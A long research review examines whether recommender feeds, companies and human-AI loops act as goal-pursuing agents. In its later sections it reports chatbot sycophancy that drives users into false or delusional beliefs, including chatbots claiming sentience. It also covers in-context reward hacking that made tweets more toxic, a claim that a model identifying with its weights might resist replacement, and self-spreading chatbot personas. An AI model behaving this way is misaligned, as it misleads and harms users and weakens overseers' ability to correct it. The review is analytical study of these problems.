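
Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the recommender's effect from users' own choices with viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users. For each of 125 histories, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one always taking the first video in the sidebar,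 one picking at random from the sidebar, and one picking at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right material, and it did not change as the bots watched more videos.

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to the history of a moderate viewer. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked like a moderate viewer's. The homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots started with 120 videos from a far-right history instead of 30, the homepage changed even more slowly, but the sidebar changed just as fast.

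After the switch, the recommender followed its users' new viewing habits. If it controlled how partisan their viewing was, the switch would have been a disturbance, which it would have counteracted by offering more far-right videos.

The results don't fit a system that keeps viewers near the political centre either. Such a system would offer more moderate videos to someone who moved away from the centre, but bots that kept watching far-right videos kept getting partisan recommendations in the sidebar. The recommendations may have been milder than the viewers' own choices simply because they included other popular or related videos alongside the viewers' favourites. Similarly, new money changes a firm's debt ratio even when nobody has a target for it.

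YouTube as a company is a better candidate. It changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that this had cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 per cent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, so their results do not show that the earlier version was harmless. They also compressed months of viewing into a few days.

The study provides little evidence about whether YouTube controls engagement, because the researchers set how long each bot watched a video and the bots could not lose interest. A recommender that aimed only at viewing time would also stop offering far-right videos to someone who had stopped choosing them. The sidebar's quick shift away from those videos therefore counts against partisanship as a controlled variable, but it is what one would expect from a system that pursues engagement.

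### When users say no

Viewers can disturb a feed on purpose, as Amy Russell did when she skipped ADHD videos. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this on TikTok with automated accounts. They found a way to copy one account's viewing history to several new ones, so they could then make accounts with the same history behave differently.

An account that had searched for cooking and watched every cooking video it met soon had a feed in which 44.5 per cent of videos were about cooking, compared with 8.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then tried different responses on copies of a cooking account:

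| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Keep watching them | 30.5% |
| Skip them | 16% |
| Mark them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was close to that of an account with no history. In 15 more runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, both skipping and the button reduced the unwanted topic, and the button usually worked better. TikTok hides the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so many users may not know about it.

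Some of the accounts later started watching the topic again. Those that had only skipped its videos before got significantly more of it than copies that kept rejecting it in 11 of 15 runs. For those that had used the button, this happened in 5 of 15 runs. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but it happened after the accounts had changed their behaviour, so it is not evidence that TikTok was acting to restore the topic. A feed that controlled the topic's share of videos would have brought it back while the accounts were still skipping it. The results fit a system that follows recent viewing and keeps some memory of earlier rejections.

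Russell had less success than the bots, perhaps because a real viewer who wants to avoid a topic may still pause on a video about it, which the bots never did. The figures may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got substantially different results. It found that watching was the strongest signal, and that TikTok may disregard explicit actions in some audits.

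A feed can also be hard to steer without resisting users' efforts to steer it. In simulations in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best method found only about 55 per cent of its target items after 200 rounds. The recommenders rarely connected the remaining items with anything the simulated users did.

### A controller inside Instagram

Instagram lets users see and edit a list of interests that its software has inferred from their activity. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) built the system at Meta, Instagram's owner, and describe it in *CLEAR*. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6 per cent of the interests they added. In a randomised experiment, turning off the parts of the software that act on these additions reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

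Removing an interest works less completely. Meta tested an extra step that lowers the ranking of videos similar to those a user has rejected. With this step, 12 per cent fewer rejected interests reappeared on the same day and 24 per cent fewer after four weeks, so most of those that had got past the existing filter still did.

The software has an unusually clear controlled variable, which is how much a user has recently seen of each interest she has declared. Suppose she adds painting. A counter tracks the painting videos in her feed, giving less weight to older ones. The software promotes painting less when the count is high and looks for more painting videos when it falls. The counter also includes videos that the ordinary recommender found by itself, so if the recommender starts showing her a lot of painting, the controller reduces its own contribution.

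Meta's engineers tested a faster version of this controller, which updated its counts in real time instead of daily and used new settings for reducing promotion. Over six days, their measure of feeds flooded with a single interest fell by 15 per cent. Faster measurement should improve control, but the new settings may account for part of the improvement.

This controller has no more of an intention than a thermostat does, because the user chooses painting and the engineers decide how much of it is too much. But it shows that part of a recommender can hold a variable steady even if the rest of the system only maximizes a score.

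Declared interests also show a difference between what people like and what holds their attention. Users liked 11.6 per cent of the videos that matched a declared interest and 9.9 per cent of other recommendations, but they spent 10 per cent less time on each matching video. These figures compare different videos and do not come from an experiment. They suggest that a system that ranked videos only by immediate viewing time might neglect some of what users had asked for.

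### Engagement, outrage and stated preferences

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this conflict more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by comparing two ways of ranking tweets. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user about both sets in mixed order.

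The engagement-based ranking selected tweets that were angrier, by about half a standard deviation, and more hostile to the other political side. These tweets made readers feel worse about that side, and readers did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. A timeline built from the tweets each user said they valued most contained less anger and hostility, though it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user.

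Other studies find a gap between what people engage with and what they ask for. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that young adults arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants said in interviews what they wanted to see. Forty-eight per cent preferred the feed built from their answers, 29 per cent preferred the baseline and the rest were neutral.

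Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a longer experiment by William Brady and colleagues on the social network Bluesky. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a feed that put the newest posts first, an engagement-based feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. A third feed, which reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts, showed less outrage than the engagement-based feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

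In these studies, outrage looks like a side effect of ranking posts to get responses. When the researchers changed the ranking, outrage fell and nothing restored it. But this was a weak test of whether outrage would return, because the researchers ran the feeds themselves. A company that lost revenue after the same change might find another way to increase responses, which could also bring back the outrage.

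The engagement-based feed on Bluesky did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared, but in Twitter's own experiments, engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. A formula that rewards predicted engagement on each post may therefore raise total engagement on one platform and have little effect on another, so researchers have to measure the outcome rather than infer it from the objective.

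### What the companies protect

The evidence of control over engagement is stronger for companies than for algorithms. Before releasing a new version of a recommender, a company usually tests it on some of its users and compares the results with those of the old version. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports one such test on a video platform. The new version raised the number of videos people watched per session by 9 per cent. The engineers also checked total view time as a guardrail metric, one that a new version is not supposed to harm. It changed by 0.03 per cent, within their 1 per cent threshold.

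A guardrail can act as one-sided control, as in Cyert and March's firms, because the company responds only when a result is bad. The new version is a possible disturbance, the test is the sensor, and holding the version back is the correction. We cannot tell from one successful test how strictly the engineers enforce the limit.

Companies have also started to use surveys, because viewing time is a poor guide to interest. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that, according to viewers, only 48 per cent of the videos Meta's older method had marked as matching their interests did so. Meta trained a model on the survey answers and added its predictions to the ranking. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Every use of the model that Meta describes also improved the company's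 top-priority measure of how many users keep coming back.

Other companies' research follows the same pattern. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) added questionnaire answers to a short-video recommender, and people spent more time in the app during a seven-day test. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) recommends a survey about what people want to see in future, partly because the answers predict next-day return better than engagement signals do.

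The signals in the formula change from viewing time to likes to survey answers, while staff still judge the results by retention and use. This suggests that the signals are means and retention is closer to the goal. But companies are more likely to publish successful tests, and in these examples satisfaction and use rose together. The most informative cases would be versions that made users happier but reduced how often they came back. If managers repeatedly rejected them, that would be good evidence that the company protects retention even when this makes users less happy.

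On present evidence, the variables fall into different groups:

| Variable | Response to a change | Most likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Recent exposure to a declared interest on Instagram | Software promotes the interest less when exposure is high and more when it is low | Controlled by the algorithm |
| Retention and total use | Staff test new versions and favour those that maintain or raise them | Probably controlled by companies, mainly against falls |
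| Late-night use on the Chinese video app | It rose after the reminders and stayed higher for weeks | No sign of control |
| Partisanship of YouTube viewing | Recommendations followed the bots' new habits | Not controlled by the algorithm, though the company may limit extreme content |
| Share of one topic on TikTok | It fell when accounts rejected the topic and often rose when they watched it again | Follows the viewer |
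| Outrage on Twitter and Bluesky | It fell when researchers ranked posts differently | Side effect of pursuing engagement |

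## Can a model, its tools and its user form one agent?

People respond to a feed mostly with taps and viewing time. They respond to a language model in sentences, and the software around the model can run programs and save notes about the user. The user and the system therefore each have many more ways to change what the other does next.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose a woman called Nadia uses an AI assistant that can operate a spreadsheet and keeps notes between conversations.

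1. Request. Nadia asks whether her idea of opening a bakery is realistic.
2. Model output. The model writes instructions for a spreadsheet. Nadia has not said how many customers to expect, so it assumes 100 a day, each spending $8.
3. Tool action. The spreadsheet works out a year's sales over 300 days and subtracts costs of $260,000.
4. Result. The figures return to the model as text: sales of $240,000 and a loss of $20,000. The model reports the loss.
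5. Stored memory. The software saves a note: "User is planning to open a bakery."
6. User's reaction. Nadia is disappointed and says that 100 customers seems low.
7. Next request. She asks for a new calculation. The model assumes 120 customers, leaves the costs unchanged and gets a profit of $28,000. A week later she asks how to tell her boss that she is leaving. The model receives the saved note along with her question and helps her write the letter.

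Nobody chose the aim of getting Nadia out of her job. She asked a question, and the note recorded it as a plan. Her disappointment made a profit look like the right answer. The model may have gone along with her because of how it was trained. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that developers train chatbots partly on users' feedback, and users often prefer answers that agree with them. This produces sycophancy, a bias towards telling users what they want to hear.

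The memory step resembles what commercial assistants do. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that products such as ChatGPT and Claude save short statements about a user and insert them as text into later conversations. A saved statement can therefore influence advice long after the user has forgotten the remark it came from.

Goals can also drift without a user in the loop. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) includes simulations of language models revising tweets to increase engagement. Each model could see its earlier attempts, and the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. Nobody had asked for toxicity, and the models received no further training.

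### A tool, or part of the user's mind?

The simplest description is that Nadia used a tool. The intentions were hers, and the assistant was like a calculator that sometimes gives bad answers. This description works well when a person specifies a task and checks the result. It works less well here because the assistant's errors depended on Nadia. Unlike a faulty calculator, it became more optimistic when she seemed disappointed.

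Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, suggested that some tools become part of the user's mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes information in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another person, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Gertler distinguishes this claim about belief from a less contentious part of their argument, that a calculator someone always carries and uses could be part of the system that does her thinking.

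Clark and Chalmers argued that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should not be disqualified because it happens outside the head. They considered Otto's notebook a good case because he always has it, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically and has endorsed its contents, though they were less sure that the endorsement was necessary.

By these standards, Nadia's mind might extend into a list of suppliers that she wrote and looks up every day. It doesn't extend into the note about the bakery, because she never read or endorsed that note, and the model consults it rather than Nadia doing so. She also didn't write the note, whereas Otto writes the entries in his notebook.

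Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who contributed to the later collection *The Extended Mind* (Menary 2010), object that coupling is not constitution, meaning that something can interact closely with a mind without being part of it. One of their comparisons is with the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature of the room, but that is no reason to think the bending extends into the room.

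They are right that constant interaction does not make two things one mind. But Clark and Chalmers also relied on the role the notebook plays for Otto, so someone who thinks a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief can still accept their conclusion about him. The objection is stronger against claims about AI that rest mainly on how closely people and models affect each other.

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that designers should treat a person and an AI system as a single cognitive unit. They suggest measuring how closely the two are coupled by how much each one's decisions reveal about the other's over time. Two chess opponents would score well on that measure, because each move depends on the one before, but they are two minds with opposite aims. Gutoreva and colleagues also want the two sides to have complementary roles, but doubles partners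 in tennis have complementary roles and are still two people.

### Partners, a new agent or neither

Nadia and the model might instead be two agents acting together, like people moving a piano. Each would then have to intend to do its part. A model that keeps to a task list has something like that intention, as when Claude kept returning to its list of 102 tasks in Schwartz's physics project. But the partnership is unequal. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on identity in AI systems, points out that a user can often roll a conversation back and try again, using what she learned the first time, while the model remembers nothing of it. If Nadia can erase the model's objections this way, the model can't easily hold her to a joint plan.

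The loop as a whole might also be a new agent. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes a network of people and AI systems as able to pursue its goal "as a unit". But Nadia's loop lacks the kind of procedure that Pettit's group agents use to settle disagreements among their members. If she and the model come up with different numbers of customers, the loop may use her number one week and the model's the next.

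The saved note comes closest to a group decision, because later replies treat it as settled. But nobody adopted it, and nothing in the software checks it against new evidence. A better candidate would be a small firm whose staff and AI model all had to follow one written plan and could revise it for stated reasons. Even then, if the owner could scrap the plan whenever she liked, the intention might be only hers.

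That leaves the view that there is no agent beyond the parts. It fits Nadia's case best, at least for intentions, because only she represents opening the bakery as a goal and can commit herself to it. But the loop may still have a tendency that neither she nor the model has alone, just as a microphone and a loudspeaker can howl together but not separately.

### Where does the AI end?

These descriptions assume that the model is a single, well-defined part. *The Artificial Self* lists several things people might mean by "the AI", none of which includes the user: the trained weights, a persona (the character the model presents), one conversation, the model with its tools and memory, a line of successive versions, or all the copies running at once.

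The paper argues that the choice of boundary affects behaviour. A system that identified with its weights might resist their replacement, while one that identified with the whole line of versions could accept it as normal. In the paper's experiments, telling a model to adopt a different boundary could change its actions as much as giving it a different goal.

This shows that self-descriptions influence models, but not that any one boundary is correct. The useful boundary depends on the question. An explanation of why the assistant helped with the resignation letter has to include the memory, because the weights contain nothing about Nadia, but a comparison of two models for sycophancy can leave her notes out.

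Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the search for a boundary. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social situations, not a property located in an individual. The attribution can change with the observer and the setting, and they cite research in which some people experienced a chatbot as an agent and others did not. They think researchers should study when people start to treat an AI system as an agent who can answer for its actions, which also matters for blame.

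Attribution is worth studying, partly because it can change what happens. If Nadia sees the assistant as a trusted adviser, she is more likely to follow its advice. But attribution cannot explain everything. The note would influence later replies even if nobody had called the assistant an agent, and erasing it would change those replies whatever Nadia believed.

### A substitution test

A loop's tendencies are easier to locate by replacing one part at a time and checking whether the tendency persists.

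Suppose researchers worry that Nadia's assistant has drifted towards agreeing with her. They collect questions on which independent advisers think she is wrong, and find that the assistant sides with her on 70 per cent of them. They then make copies of the loop, change one part of each, and measure agreement the next day and again after six weeks of normal use.

| Change | Agreement the next day | Agreement after six weeks |
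|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Different model, same user and notes | 45% | 68% |
| Different user, same model and notes | 50% | 67% |
| Notes erased, same model and user | 40% | 69% |

In these figures, agreement drops the day after each change, which shows that every part contributes. It then climbs back each time, which suggests that the remaining parts rebuild it. For example, Nadia's reactions push the new model towards agreement, and the software saves new notes about what she likes. If only the change of model had made a difference, and the new rate had lasted, the tendency would look like a trait of the old model.

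The researchers would need to pair the new model with strangers, because it might drift to 68 per cent with anybody. They would also need to keep every part in place but cut one connection between them, for instance by hiding Nadia's reactions from the model. If agreement still climbs, her reactions are not the cause.

Recovery alone would not show that the loop controls agreement, because feedback that only pushed agreement up to a ceiling would produce the same table. The researchers could instruct the model to agree with everything for a week and then withdraw the instruction. A loop that held agreement near 70 per cent would bring it back down, while one that only pushed agreement up might leave it higher.

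### Replacing the model

No study has run the whole test, but several have replaced one part. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model, using 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. For each user message, a new model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. Another model then judged whether the reply showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious.

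| Model replying | Rate of delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | about 70% |
| GPT-4o, answering again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The third row is the baseline for the others. The researchers chose these passages because the original replies were harmful, so a second attempt by much the same model was likely to look better through mean reversion alone. GPT-5.4 should therefore be compared with 50 per cent rather than 86. The difference is still large, and because the user's words were identical, it is a difference between models.

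Longer conversation histories made some behaviours more common. With 350 extra earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. The conversation therefore contributes to the behaviour, in addition to the model's own tendency. But the users never received the new replies, so the study cannot show whether a user would have led a more cautious model back into the old pattern or followed the model in abandoning it.

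### Replacing the memory

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's conversations, or with a short profile that software had extracted from those conversations.

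| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with a student's conversations | Change with a student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

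GPT 4.1 Mini's 73 per cent sycophancy rate is a trait of the model, since it occurred without a user or a memory. Gemini was far more sycophantic with a profile than without one, so its higher rate belongs to the combination of model and profile. Memory did not have this effect on GPT 5.1.

Some of the increase had nothing to do with the students. When Jain and colleagues supplied unrelated conversations of similar length instead, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of their effect.

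Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models with stored memories and report a far higher figure, a median failure rate of 97 per cent on 200 items about sycophancy. They used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure shows how vulnerable models are to such combinations, not how often assistants with memory flatter people in ordinary use.

### What happens to the person

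The person in the loop also changes, so replacing models and memories leaves out half of the loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in 1,401 people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

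A neural network trained on their answers said "more sad" for 65 per cent of new groups. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias, its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it said "more sad" every time, because there was nothing else to learn and the slightly more common answer was always its best guess.

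New participants then judged the faces and saw the network's answer after each judgement. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. By the last block of trials, 61.4 per cent of their initial answers were "sad".

Glickman and Sharot also replaced the network's answers with other people's, and participants did not become more biased. In the last block, the rate of sad answers reached 55.3 per cent when participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and 54.6 per cent when they saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI. The effect therefore depended on both the answers themselves and who or what participants thought had given them, which supports Timaite and Castelle's interest in attribution.

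This is good evidence that a model can amplify people's bias and that the model's bias can spread to people. It doesn't show what happens when this cycle repeats, because the last group's answers were never used to train the network. A model can also improve people's judgments. In a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the effects were equally large, so they may find it hard to notice when a model is biasing them.

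Similar effects occur in more realistic decisions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly. Groups of people and models can also do better than models alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites research in which groups of AI models lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

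### Closing the loop

Chandra and colleagues simulated a complete loop between a user and a chatbot. The user starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each round she states an opinion, and she is more likely to state one she is confident in. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up.

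The user reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each piece of evidence is right with probability 0.6, so every supporting reply multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5:

| Supporting replies, minus opposing ones | Confidence in the opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 12 | 99% |

After one supporting reply, the user is more likely to state the same opinion again, which brings another supporting reply. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent confident within 100 rounds that vaccines were dangerous. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still select which truths to report. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly.

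The researchers then removed the feedback by testing a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of what the user had said. Some users still ended up with false beliefs, but significantly fewer than with a sycophantic chatbot that made things up equally often. The feedback explains the difference, so this is the clearest evidence here of a tendency that belongs to the loop. The evidence is limited because both the user and the chatbot were simulated.

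The loop has no target for what the user believes. It amplifies whichever opinion gains an early lead. If she changes her mind, the sycophantic replies change too, so the agreement stays constant. The drift towards an extreme belief is therefore a tendency of the whole loop, driven by the chatbot's habit of agreeing, and neither the drift nor the habit requires an intention to mislead her.

Real conversations contain patterns that fit this account. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of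 the conversation was on average more than twice as long. These are correlations among people who all reported harm, so they cannot show how often such spirals happen or which side usually starts them.

### Personas that change hosts

Some of those users worried about losing "their" chatbot. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it, doing by hand what memory software does automatically.

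Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes such personas spreading between people. Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts and found users who said their AI had "awakened" and posted its manifestos about spirals and consciousness. They also shared "seeds", prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few with ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Most cases began with GPT-4o, but most large models could keep a persona going once a user had one.

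Lopez concludes that the persona is the real agent and the model is only its substrate. The personas pass part of the substitution test, since they can survive a change of model and, through seeds, a change of user. But a chain letter also survives changes of reader and printer, and it has no intentions. Prompts that get people to share them will become common whether or not anything intends them to spread, much like the profitable firms in Alchian's account. The evidence is also informal and comes from people who chose to post.

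The models may supply much of the content. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found recurring themes of resonance, persistence and the model as a carrier in experiments where messages spread between AI models, so at least part of the pattern does not require people. A slower loop may also run through training data. Some of the manifestos Lopez read were meant to influence future models, and *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how chatbots came to describe an invented eye condition as real after academics posted two bogus papers about it.

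A better test would give the same seed to several models and to randomly chosen users, including some with no interest in AI consciousness. If the persona faded whenever the user ignored it, its persistence would depend on people who wanted to keep it. If it kept steering uninterested users back to its themes, and found new ways to do so when they changed the subject, the case that it had a goal would be stronger.

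## Does treating the whole as an agent improve prediction and intervention?

Treating a company or a human-AI loop as one agent can be useful, even to someone who doubts that it really has a goal, if doing so correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes one of its parts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a group as a collective agent when a simpler model, with a single agent that rationally pursues a goal, predicts how the group responds to interventions on its members. Under this definition, the members need not share plans or think of themselves as a group.

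The method uses translation rules to link a detailed causal model to a simple one. The detailed model contains every member, what each can do and what each wants. The simple model replaces several members with one agent. For example, the rules might translate a tax on some of a country's citizens in the detailed model into a change in the country's own preferences in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if intervening on the members and summarising the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and working out what the single agent would do.

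A valid abstraction has to agree with the detailed model, so it cannot predict better than a detailed model that is complete and correct. But it may need far less computation, and people can use it when they don't have the detailed model. For example, managers who wonder how a rival will respond to a price cut seldom know who attends the rival's pricing meetings.

### A goal that neither part has

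One example is the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning. One part of the program, the critic, predicts the reward for each action and is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. The other part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose the actor can go left or right. Going left leads to a meadow with probability 0.2, and going right leads there with probability 0.7. Otherwise the actor ends up in a swamp. At first the meadow gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the swamp with probability 0.1. Then an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities.

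| Action | Predicted reward before the swap | Predicted reward after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 |
| Right | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 |

Before the swap the actor goes right, and it switches to left once the critic has learned the new probabilities. The critic maximises accuracy and the actor maximises the critic's prediction, so neither part maximises the reward. But an observer who assumes that the whole program seeks the reward will predict both choices.

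Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction here. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that both descriptions of such a program were accurate, but gave no argument for the one-agent description. The proof also solves the puzzle of why a standard analysis of the separate parts finds that neither has an incentive to influence the state of its surroundings, although the program as a whole clearly does. If that state were a viewer's mood, an engineer who checked each part separately could miss the program's incentive to change it.

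The one-agent model covers only some interventions, however. If an engineer stops the critic from learning just before the swap, the critic still predicts 0.66 for going right, so the actor keeps going right. An agent that wanted the reward would go left. The one-agent model cannot represent this change because it leaves out the critic. It is therefore a good guide to changing the program's surroundings but not to repairing the program.

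The definition must also exclude empty goals. Anything can count as rationally pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well, but this description predicts nothing, so no behavior could contradict it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations. A thermostat that keeps the rule "switch on when cold" after someone replaces the furnace with a cooler does not meet this condition. They also prove that parts whose policies never respond to anything cannot make up a non-trivial agent, provided that the simple model doesn't merge different inputs to the agent.

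This safeguard rules out empty goals but not contrived ones, so an observer still has to name a plausible goal before seeing the behaviour, as with measures of goal-directedness for single systems.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents can have the same goal and still not act as a single agent. Suppose two departments each choose between old and new software, and both want the company to gain as much as possible. The company gains 2 if both choose the new software, 1 if both keep the old, and nothing if they choose differently (payoffs from an example by Jørgensen and colleagues).

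If both departments are using the old software, switching alone would reduce the gain from 1 to 0, so neither switches. A single agent in charge of both would switch them together. The one-agent model therefore predicts that both will use the new software, but the departments can get stuck on the old software.

The model becomes accurate if each department assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then pick the new software. A head office that chose for both would have the same effect. So whether the departments form a collective agent depends on how they make decisions as well as on what they want.

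### Five countries and three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues tested this on a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. Citizen *i*'s benefit is

*a*ᵢ*q* − *b*ᵢ*q*² − *d*ᵢ*Q*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, and they lose from everyone's. The simulated interventions, which could represent taxes or campaigns, lowered *a*ᵢ by different amounts for different citizens.

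The one-agent model gives each country a formula of the same form, with its own *A*, *B* and *D*, and assumes that the country chooses the best level for itself given the world total:

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

The simulation compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

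A country with three citizens shows how differently these rules respond to a tax. Suppose *b* is 1 for everyone, nobody minds the world total, and the citizens prefer levels of 3, 4 and 8. A tax then reduces the third citizen's preferred level from 8 to 6.

| Rule | Pollution before the tax | Pollution after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 5 | 4.33 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Random dictator | 3, 4 or 8 | 3, 4 or 6 |

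In the full simulation, a neural network learned from 1,000 sample interventions how changes in citizens' preferences affect their countries' preferences. The researchers then compared the model's predictions for 500 new interventions with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without an intervention.

| Rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | Change in error |
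|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | down 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | down 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | up 9.3% |

The VCG result was partly guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' formulas gives another formula of the same form. Under this rule, each country therefore provably acts as one agent, and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median result is more informative because no such proof exists for it.

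Under the random dictator rule, the model did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. Each draw puts a perfectly rational person in charge, but usually a different one. Some of the error is unavoidable because the draw is random. The country resembles a company whose target changes with every new chief executive, where finding out who is in charge is more useful than attributing a goal to the company as a whole.

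In the simulation, the same people with the same preferences can be easy or hard to model as one agent, depending on how they combine their votes. This is a good reason to study how a company makes decisions before saying what it wants. But Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for real firms or platforms. It assumes that the votes settle into an equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own vote. A feed whose software and users keep adapting to each other may never reach one. Researchers also can't run 1,000 experiments on a real company like Toshiba to learn the translation rules.

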